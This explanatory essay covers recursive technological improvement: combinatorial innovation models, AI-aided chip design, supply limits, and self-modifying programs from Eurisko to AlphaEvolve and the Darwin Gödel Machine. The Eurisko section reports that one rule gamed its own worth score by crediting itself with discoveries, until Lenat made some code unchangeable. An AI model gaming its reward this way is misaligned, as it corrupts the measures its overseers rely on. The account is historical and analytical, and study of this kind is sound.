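Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tried out the idea in an artificial world where every technology is a logic circuit, a device that turns input digits (0s and 1s) into output digits. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004; published in *Complexity* in 2006) starts with a single component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. It also lists needs, such as negation, AND and OR with up to 15 inputs, comparing two numbers, and adding numbers of up to eight binary digits.

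Each step of the simulation worked as follows:

1. The program picked between 2 and 12 components at random and wired them together.
2. It worked out the new circuit's truth table, which gives the output for every possible input.
3. It kept the circuit if this table came closer to one of the needs than any existing circuit did, or if the circuit did the same job as an existing one at lower cost, measured mainly by the number of components.
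4. A circuit that passed became a single component for later steps. It also replaced the circuit it had beaten, wherever that one was in use.

The third rule gave credit for partial success. In one run the program kept a circuit that added two-digit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong. It later made a correct adder by attaching a few parts that fixed the error.

Within 250,000 steps, the most complex circuits included an adder for four-digit numbers, a test of whether two four-digit numbers are equal, and an eight-input exclusive OR, though no single run produced all of them. Arthur and Polak then cut the list of needs to those they considered useful for building adders, and an eight-digit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a four-digit adder. *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur's popular account of the work, mentions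 the eight-digit adder but not the shortened list.

An eight-digit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 different functions of that size. Random wiring would essentially never produce the right one in one step. The program reached the adder by first finding simpler circuits that were useful enough to keep.

Arthur and Polak showed how much the simpler needs mattered by removing one of them, the full adder, from the program's list. A full adder adds two digits and a carried digit, as people do in each column when they add on paper. Without this need on the list, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random truth tables of the same size, and it often failed when the final goals were random. The method works when complicated needs can be met by repeating simpler solutions,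 as in arithmetic, but it is an open question how much of real technology is like this.

Long stretches passed with little change, then a key circuit appeared and several others followed quickly. New circuits also made old ones obsolete, and when a circuit lost its last use, its specialised parts became obsolete too. Over 20 runs, the sizes of these waves of obsolescence roughly followed a power law, in which small waves are common, large ones are rare, and no size is typical. Arthur and Polak took this as a sign of self-organised criticality, the state of a sandpile in which one more grain may move a few grains or set off a landslide. The evidence is thin, as they partly conceded, because the network was never large enough to produce a wide range of sizes.

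The program was fully autonomous in the sense that nobody chose or corrected any step once it was running. But people had written the list of needs, and the program built an eight-digit adder with one list and no adder with another. The search method also stayed the same throughout. In Yudkowsky's terms, the object level supplied better and better parts to a meta level that never improved, whereas the meta level does improve in some AI programs that now evolve code.

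### The adjacent-possible equation

The biologist Stuart Kauffman coined the term "adjacent possible" in 1996 for molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction away from those that do. He and others later applied it to technology. In an example from ProSocial World (2025), an axe with a handle was in the adjacent possible hundreds of thousands of years ago, but a train was not, because nobody had a steam engine.

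Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned this into an equation. In their model, people can modify one existing item or combine two or more, and each attempt has some chance of producing a useful new item. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analysed a convenient version in which a combination of i parts succeeds with probability a^i, so each extra part multiplies the chance of success by a.

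The number of new items per step has a simple formula. Suppose there are M items in stock. Each is either left out of a combination, which contributes a factor of 1, or included, which contributes a factor of a. Adding up the chances of all possible combinations gives (1 + a) multiplied by itself M times. One of those combinations is empty, so it has to come off:

new items per step = (1 + a)^M − 1

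With a at 0.1, the expected numbers are:

| Stock M | From one item | From two | From three | From four or more | Total | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 29% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 12 | 20 | 80 | 116 | 233% |

A small stock grows mostly through changes to single items, at a little over 10 per cent a step. Larger combinations rarely succeed, but the number of possible combinations rises so fast that they eventually account for most of the growth. A stock of 10 items grows to 20 after four steps, 36 after six, 67 after seven and 666 after eight. After nine steps, the number of items has 28 digits.

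If only pairs can be combined, the growth exponent p is about 2 once the stock M is large, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the stock. Combinations of up to four items give a p of about 4. With no limit on the number of parts, growth eventually outpaces every power of M. In continuous time, the stock becomes infinite at a definite date in all these versions, but in a model that moves in steps it stays finite.

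The sudden rise begins when M is near 1/a. Steel and colleagues set a at 0.01 and started with 10 items. The explosion took 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12, so someone who knows the parameters can predict its timing fairly well. It is much harder to predict from the early part of the curve alone. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, studied a variant in which changes to single items are far more common than combinations. The stock grew at a steady exponential rate for about 200 steps and then exploded with essentially no warning. A long record of steady growth therefore does not rule out this kind of explosion or provide evidence for one.

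Old items also disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived. In the example where a is 0.1, a stock of 10 gains 16 per cent a step, so it shrinks if more than 16 per cent of items disappear each step. The balance between gains and losses is unstable, because a stock slightly above it gains more than it loses and grows ever faster, while one slightly below it shrinks to nothing.

Extinction therefore strongly affects whether the explosion happens but usually has little effect on when. In one case described by Cortês and colleagues, the explosion comes after 85 steps if there is no extinction, and the critical loss rate is 0.5 per cent a step. At 0.49 per cent, the explosion takes 327 steps, and at 1 per cent it never happens. When Steel and colleagues added random variation and a loss rate of 1 per cent, seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. The mixed result is unsurprising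 because their starting stock gained about 1.05 per cent a step, only slightly more than it lost, so chance could easily decide the outcome. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards.

Items can also stay in use but become less fruitful as they age. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes related work in which ageing prevents the singularity in some cases.

### Fitting the equation to history

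Koppl and colleagues used the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argued that people had tinkered in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and that a long quiet period followed by a sudden take-off was inevitable. In their view, the take-off needed no special cause, such as English institutions or Protestant belief, and it began in England largely by accident. They fitted a model of this kind to world output from AD 1 to 2015. In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues extended the argument to US patents filed between 1835 and 2010.

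The 2018 model's fit to world output is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model takes population from historical estimates. Population rose more than fortyfold over the period, so much of the curve's shape comes from outside the equation. The model also starts with only 50 or 88 kinds of goods in AD 1, while Steel and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, estimate that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of tools three thousand years earlier. So M cannot be a literal count of goods, and it's hard to say what else it measures.

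In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) objects that the model's parameters were chosen to produce the hockey-stick shape. He singles out the rule that no combination may have more than four parts, when even a pencil has five. This is a little unfair, because each part can itself be an assembly, so a pencil could be built in two stages. But he is right that the cap matters. With the 2018 success rates, a stock of 50 goods gains about 0.3 of a good in the first step. Without the cap, it would gain about thirty million, and the long quiet period would vanish. Steel and colleagues also capped combinations at four, but their success rate falls a hundredfold with each extra part, so the cap barely changed the timing.

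Diamond objects more broadly that fixed success rates leave no role for inventors, entrepreneurs and governments. Koppl and colleagues addressed part of this in 2018. They wrote that rulers who seize new goods lower the chance of success, but that even a very low chance eventually leads to take-off. That may be true of the equation, but if take-off is delayed by a thousand years, the delay is most of what a historian wants to explain.

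### Whether parts or testing set the pace

Patents offer a more direct test, because US patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) analysed patents from 1790 to 2010, using about 161,000 codes, and found that 77 per cent of patents combined at least two. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but throughout the whole period about 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination that nobody had patented before.

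This is good evidence that inventors mostly work with existing parts, but it gives no sign of an explosion. The number of new combinations rose in proportion to the number of patents, even though the number of possible combinations grew enormously. The codes allow about 13 billion pairs, while the United States had granted fewer than ten million patents by 2010. Inventors were never close to running out of combinations, so more possibilities should not have sped them up much.

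They lacked the capacity to find out which combinations work. The equation leaves this out, since it gives every possible combination a chance at every step without accounting for the effort of testing it. In the worked example with 50 items, there are about 10^15 combinations and 116 successes, so someone choosing at random would test roughly ten trillion combinations for each useful result. Trying only pairs would be far more sensible, since one in a hundred succeeds, but the number of new items would then depend on how many tests people can run.

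The economist Martin Weitzman had reached a similar conclusion in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through his model, in which ideas combine in pairs and the number of possible ideas soon explodes. Turning a possible idea into a working one takes research effort, however, and that effort becomes the limit, so long-run growth depends on how much the economy invests in research. Cortês and colleagues also recognised that the number of inventors could restrain the explosion, but left an equation with that limit for future work.

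Data on new products in Sweden support the same conclusion. In *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (2022, final version 2025), Taalbi studied products that Swedish organisations introduced between 1908 and 2016. The rate of innovation rose in proportion to the number of past innovations, which corresponds to a p of about 1 and gives exponential growth but no explosion. The result partly reflects differences between organisations, so it may not hold for a whole economy. Kremer's estimate of technology's direct effect on invention was lower still.

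Other researchers model the adjacent possible without any explosion. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) draws on evidence that novelties in many fields follow Heaps' law, a pattern known in linguistics. The more of a long text someone has read, the longer they wait for a word they haven't seen before. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports a similar slowdown in record-breaking improvements. They arrive in bursts, as in Arthur and Polak's simulation, but their number grows more slowly than the number of attempts. If that holds generally, progress speeds up only when the rate of attempts grows fast.

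Inventors choose their attempts selectively, which helps them get more from limited testing. Youn and colleagues found that inventors reuse some combinations far more often than would be expected by chance. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language people use about two technologies becomes more alike years before a patent combines them, so part of the search can be observed in advance. Choosing better combinations to test raises the number of successes per test, and a technology that improved this choice would feed back into invention more strongly than one that only added another component to combine.

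Unusual combinations may not be the most important ones. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) reviews evidence that they are not, including a study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents in which new topics came more often from work within one field than from mixing distant fields. This evidence weakens the case for predicting breakthroughs from unusual pairings, but it does not contradict Arthur's thesis, since people working within a field also build on existing parts. Relying on patent codes also limits what studies can find. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026), for instance, defines a new technology as the first pairing of two codes. This definition is practical, but studies that use it cannot detect new technologies that arose in any other way.

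### Complexity that nobody aims at

The evidence that complexity has risen is better than the evidence that it has exploded. In the nineteenth century nearly half of US patents had a single code, compared with about 12 per cent by 2010, and the average number of codes per patent rose slowly. The codes cover only what is new in an invention, so they are a rough guide to how many parts it has.

Combination and selection together can increase complexity without any designer aiming for it. The inventors of the triode were not trying to make broadcasting possible. Arthur and Polak's program, which had no rule favouring intricate circuits, kept whatever met a need, and some needs could only be met by building on earlier circuits.

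The same selection can also reduce complexity. Arthur and Polak's program replaced circuits when it found versions with fewer components, which usually removed useless parts. Diamond cites electric cars, which have fewer moving parts than petrol cars. He notes that Arthur expected technologies to grow more elaborate until a simpler principle replaced them. Diamond also cites the iPhone, which replaced his phone, camera and music player, though it is a much more complex machine than any of them.

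## Computers used to design computers

Most of an iPhone's complexity is inside its chips, which engineers could not have designed without earlier chips. Engineers describe a new processor in code, and design software running on existing computers works out where its parts should go. The finished processor can then run the same software faster or handle a larger design. Processors become components of later machines, as amplifiers did in radio equipment, but they also help engineers design the next processors.

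### What design software does

In 1971 people drew the layout of Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, by hand, and it had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon. The number of transistors doubled about 26 times in those 53 years, or about once every two years, the pace known as Moore's law after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. Someone who placed one transistor a second without a break would need about 6,600 years to lay out the B200.

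Software does this work in stages. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe a typical sequence:

1. Logic synthesis turns the engineers' code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
2. Macro placement positions the large ready-made blocks, which are mostly memory.
3. The software adds wiring for power and then fits the individual gates around the blocks, a step called cell placement.
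4. It builds a network that carries the clock signal, which keeps all the parts in step.
5. Routing connects everything without letting the wires get too crowded.
6. A last round of optimisation and checks covers signal timing, power use and the factory's design rules.

Even the second stage is too large for a complete search. Ariane, a small open-source processor that researchers often use as a test, has 133 memory blocks of the same size, each with its own connections. With exactly 133 places to put them, there would be about 10^226 possible arrangements. The software therefore looks for a good layout without trying to prove it is the best.

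The number of transistors on a leading processor has grown about 90-million-fold since the 4004, while design teams have grown from a handful of engineers to hundreds or thousands. Automation made up most of the difference. It also made the work more autonomous, because software now places the individual gates, although people still decide what a chip should do and check the results. Common estimates put the cost of designing a chip for the newest factories at several hundred million dollars, but companies rarely publish their figures.

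### Solomonoff's hardware explosion

When people still had most of the ideas in this loop, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, considered what would happen if machines took over. In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, AI does all the research behind Moore's law, and computing speed first doubles in two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

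The original model, from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes a budget:

dc/dt = Rx

dx/dt = acx

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, and a is set so that the price of computing halves every four years while c stays at 1, its starting value. Once the machines match the human researchers, c is 2 and the price halves in two years. When c is large, its growth is proportional to c², so the growth exponent p is 2, as in von Foerster's population formula.

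Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025 a machine workforce equal to the world's computer scientists would cost $100 million. If somebody spent $10 million a year from then on, the model would reach infinity in about 11 years. At $100 million a year it would take under five years, and at $1 million a year a little over 21.

He expected the equations to break down before then, probably because computing would stop getting cheaper at an exponential rate. That trend had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He added in an afterthought that a machine with n times the capacity might do much more than n times the research, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than human colleagues can.

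The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require hardware to improve exponentially. In Ord's account, the time needed to develop each generation is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines used to design it. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the steps take 2, ½, 2/9 and ⅛ years, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the steps take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on, and the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

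### Why Moore's law did not accelerate

Solomonoff's model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up research budgets at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the wages of skilled workers.

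Research increased eightfold between 1971 and 2014 by a narrow definition and 26-fold by a broad one. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but this is misleading because the company accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

An 18-fold rise in research over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If the amount of research had stayed fixed, transistor numbers would have grown with a p of about 0.8, slightly too low even for exponential growth. Moore's law held steady because companies kept spending more on research.

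The estimate of 0.8 already includes the benefit of better design tools. Automation let each engineer handle vastly more transistors, but the difficulty of improving chips grew faster than the tools and accumulated knowledge could offset. A strong feedback loop can therefore exist alongside steady exponential growth, because rising difficulty cancels out the help that better computers give to the next improvement, and extra spending makes up the shortfall.

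In a note on an earlier version of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to using exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it needs about 25 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. This is a good objection to the word "harder", but the speed claim is about percentage growth, so a constant rate is the natural comparison.

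The 14 per cent figure can also be put into Ord's simplified version of the model:

| Who does the research | First four doublings (years) | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no added difficulty | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| AI, each doubling 14% harder | 2, 1.14, 0.65, 0.37 | 4.7 years |
| AI, 14% harder, minimum of one year per doubling | 2, 1.14, 1, 1 | never |
| A fixed number of people, 14% harder | 2, 2.3, 2.6, 3 | never |
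| 14% more people for each doubling | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |

The added difficulty delays the singularity by only eight months, because the AI workforce doubles while the task becomes 14 per cent harder. The finding by Bloom and colleagues therefore explains why human researchers did not produce an explosion, but it is weak evidence that AI researchers could not.

The minimum time per generation makes a much bigger difference. If no generation of chips takes less than a year and each brings one doubling, growth settles at a constant rate, twice as fast as Moore's law. Larger gains per generation could still make growth faster than exponential, though without a singularity. The obstacles he lists to Solomonoff's explosion include capital, physical limits and the time needed to produce new chips, as well as rising research needs.

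### Kurzweil's longer curve

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects people to keep overcoming such obstacles. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he proposed the law of accelerating returns, which holds that when one technology nears its limits, inventors find another to replace it. He extended Moore's law back to about 1900 by plotting how much computing a fixed sum could buy, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. On his chart, the growth rate rises over the century.

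Kurzweil's equations support acceleration less than the chart suggests. In their basic form, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. That makes p exactly 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises only when Kurzweil adds exponentially growing spending on computing, so the acceleration comes from extra money unless the loop also generates that money. Ord notes that Kurzweil also suggested growth proportional to A log A, partly because it avoids a singularity.

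Critics accuse Kurzweil of selecting data points to fit his law. Any such chart can include only a few of the many machines that existed in each period, and there is no neutral way to compare a mechanical calculator with a modern processor. In one updated version of the chart, the last seven points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which are extremely fast at parallel arithmetic but unsuited to much of what general-purpose computers do. Any reasonable selection would show an enormous rise over the century. But Kurzweil's argument for acceleration requires the growth rate itself to increase, and whether the chart shows that depends much more on which machines are included.

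### AlphaChip and its critics

Google applied AI more directly to chip design with AlphaChip, a program that places the large blocks on a chip. Google has used it to design several generations of its TPU, the chip on which it trains and runs AI models. AlphaChip learns by trial and error. It puts blocks on a grid one at a time, other software arranges the remaining gates in clusters, and the program receives a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is. In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those made by humans.

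*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. It also describes a blind test from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

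Other researchers have struggled to check these results. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Igor Markov argues that the *Nature* paper left out important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues reply that *Nature* investigated and upheld the paper, and that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Google did not provide benchmark results when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them.

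The most detailed outside tests come from Cheng and colleagues. Their first study found that older methods worked better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues objected that the study used too little computing power, stopped training too early, relied on outdated chip designs and skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips. An updated version of the study, covering work up to November 2025, addressed most of these complaints by using Google's own pre-trained model, training for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested and adding newer designs.

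AlphaChip still did worse overall. The researchers compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that worsen the layout. Annealing needed less wire in seven of nine tests, although AlphaChip did better on one measure of signal timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests on larger designs. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor laid out for an older factory process, show how much the methods differed:

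| Method | Wire length (metres) | Power (watts) | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4.57 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 896 |
| Commercial tool (Cadence) | 23.1 | 4.43 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4.47 | not applicable |

The commercial tool's layout used 30 per cent less wire than AlphaChip's, but this reduced the chip's power use by only 3 per cent. On this evidence, better block placement would speed up the loop only slightly, whichever side is right about AlphaChip.

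The most important claim about AlphaChip for recursive optimisation is that it gets better with experience. In Google's test on Ariane, the pre-trained version took six hours to reach a result that the version without pre-training only approached after 48. Cheng and colleagues found no such time saving on their versions of Ariane, but pre-training did help with a 532-block design on which training from scratch failed. They also know of no successful reproduction of the *Nature* results in a journal or at a conference.

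Google is unlikely to put poor layouts into chips on which it spends billions, so its use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that they beat the best current alternatives. According to Goldie and colleagues, the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it scored better than human experts.

AI has since spread to other stages of chip design. Synopsys and Cadence, the leading sellers of design software, offer machine-learning tools that search for better settings across the whole design process. In 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. That year Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to use AI to design the chips that AI runs on. Speeding up design from start to finish would strengthen the loop more than improving block placement, because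 it would shorten the generation time.

### Revenue that buys more chips

AI companies also sell what their chips produce and use the revenue to get more chips. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI. By itself, this loop grows like a savings account, because buying chips does not improve the next chip. It becomes recursive optimisation when some of the money pays for better chips or better AI, which is why some growth models add economic loops to the research loop.

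In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, the companies would need savings, loans or new investors to keep expanding. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building computing capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes.

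The hardware loop is growing quickly but does not appear to be accelerating. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If so, spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year, contributing somewhat more to the 2.5-fold increase than better chips did.

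In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the index behind the first figure also takes account of memory and communication between chips. By this measure, hardware improvements are adding to the supply of AI labour much faster than the growth in computing capacity alone would suggest.

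### Factories and power lines

Chip supply can grow only as fast as the slowest part of its supply chain, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Epoch AI found that four AI chip designers already used more than 90 per cent of this memory by value that year, and a similar share of advanced packaging. They cannot get much more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on suppliers building new capacity.

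Better software can help engineers plan a factory, but it does little to speed up construction. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip typically takes months to make. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, though companies can build it while the factories are making the chips.

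These delays limit the benefit of faster design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation of chips takes 24 months to design and six months to make and test. AI that designed chips ten times as fast would cut the total from 30 months to 8.4. Another tenfold speedup in design would cut it only to about 6.2, because almost all the remaining time would be manufacturing and testing.

Electricity is a separate limit. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven. According to Epoch AI, chips' energy efficiency has improved about as fast as the amount of computing they provide per dollar, so demand for electricity rises roughly in proportion to spending on chips.

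The International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to the news outlet Asianet Newsable (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The outlet reports that the agency lists grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging among the limits on growth. The outlet adds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, so companies will not build all of them. Better software may find spare capacity in existing grids, but utilities still need permits, transformers and new power lines.

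The agency's projection is hard to reconcile with recent chip sales. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the electricity needed to run each quarter's new chips will rise about tenfold between 2026 and 2030. Either chip sales will grow much more slowly than they have since 2024, or data centres will use far more power than the agency expects.

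## Programs that rewrite their own code

Making and testing a chip takes months, but a computer can run a changed program within seconds. A program that improves itself could therefore complete each round of changes and testing much faster than a chip designer can. Researchers have tried to build such programs for more than forty years. The first to get far ran out of useful changes, and the evidence is mixed on whether newer ones have overcome that problem.

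### Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It followed about 250 rules of thumb, such as examining extreme cases of anything promising. Starting from simple ideas about sets, AM arrived at multiplication and prime numbers, but after that it found less and less. Lenat thought its rules suited its starting concepts better than the ones it had reached, and AM could not write new rules.

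Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored its rules in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a rule could create, change or delete other rules. In 1981 he entered it in the championship of a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko simulated battles overnight, and in the mornings Lenat read the results and threw out bad ideas. It won with nearly a hundred ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory.

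Eurisko was less successful at improving its own rules. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). A mathematical concept in AM was a few lines of code, and a small random change to it often produced another sensible concept. Rules of thumb needed much more code, and a random change usually turned them into nonsense. Lenat split each rule into small labelled parts, which made useful changes more likely, but they still became rarer over time. He came to think the program had too little knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

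Eurisko gave each rule a numerical worth, and one early rule soon had almost the highest worth possible. Lenat found that this rule looked for highly rated discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. He had to add a small amount of code that no rule could change.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that would rule out bad changes. His Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms describing the hardware, the software, what is known about the environment, and the goal. The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that switching now would serve the goal better than continuing to search, which might find an even better rewrite. The proof searcher is also code, so the machine can rewrite its own method of improvement.

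In practice, hardly any useful change comes with such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool would seem to help, but it might confuse a system built around a different model, and nobody can tell which by reasoning alone. A faster proof searcher would not help, because the axioms would have to describe exactly how the AI model behaves on tasks it has not yet seen. Some beneficial changes may also have no proof at all, because of the incompleteness theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version of the machine existed until language models became powerful enough to act as agents, and the recent systems it inspired test their changes instead of proving that they help.

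### Testing changes instead of proving them

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-known example of the newer approach. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes the instructions, some starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any new version of the code.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from an archive and puts them into a prompt.
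3. A language model proposes a change.
4. The system compiles the changed code, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best versions that work correctly go into the archive, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The archive keeps some lower-scoring programs for variety, along with the highest scorers. For example, it might keep both the best short program and the best long one, because the weaker of the two could later lead to a better program.

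The cycle resembles Arthur and Polak's experiment with logic circuits, except that their program wired parts together at random. A language model is trained on a huge amount of human-written code, so a much larger share of its changes make sense. This solves much of the problem that stopped Eurisko.

AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of Google's Gemini models, which propose its code changes. Training these models involves multiplying very large matrices, which the chips do in blocks, and AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for dividing up the work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and relied on measured running times. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new rule made this part of the code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

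This feedback is weak. If a 23 per cent speedup of the matrix code shortened training by only 1 per cent, even eliminating that code's running time would have shortened it by only about 5 per cent. Training a model faster also doesn't make it propose better code. Google could use the time saved to train the next model a little longer, but AlphaEvolve would have to find many such savings before they noticeably improved its own proposals.

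Most of AlphaEvolve's other successes are valuable but do even less to help it find further improvements. It found a better way of scheduling tasks, which Google Cloud says recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Spanner, Google's large distributed database, by 20 per cent. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

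AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of human help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used it to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible result. But its designs often did worse on data held back from the search, and people had to find out why before starting a longer run.

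### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same cycle to the code of an AI agent. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that controls the model's prompts, tools and memory. The agent rewrites its own harness while the model stays unchanged.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. Each new agent was first tested on 10 programming tasks, and those that did well were tested on more. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, including versions that scored lower than their parents.

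After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The starting agent had solved 20 per cent. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
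| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

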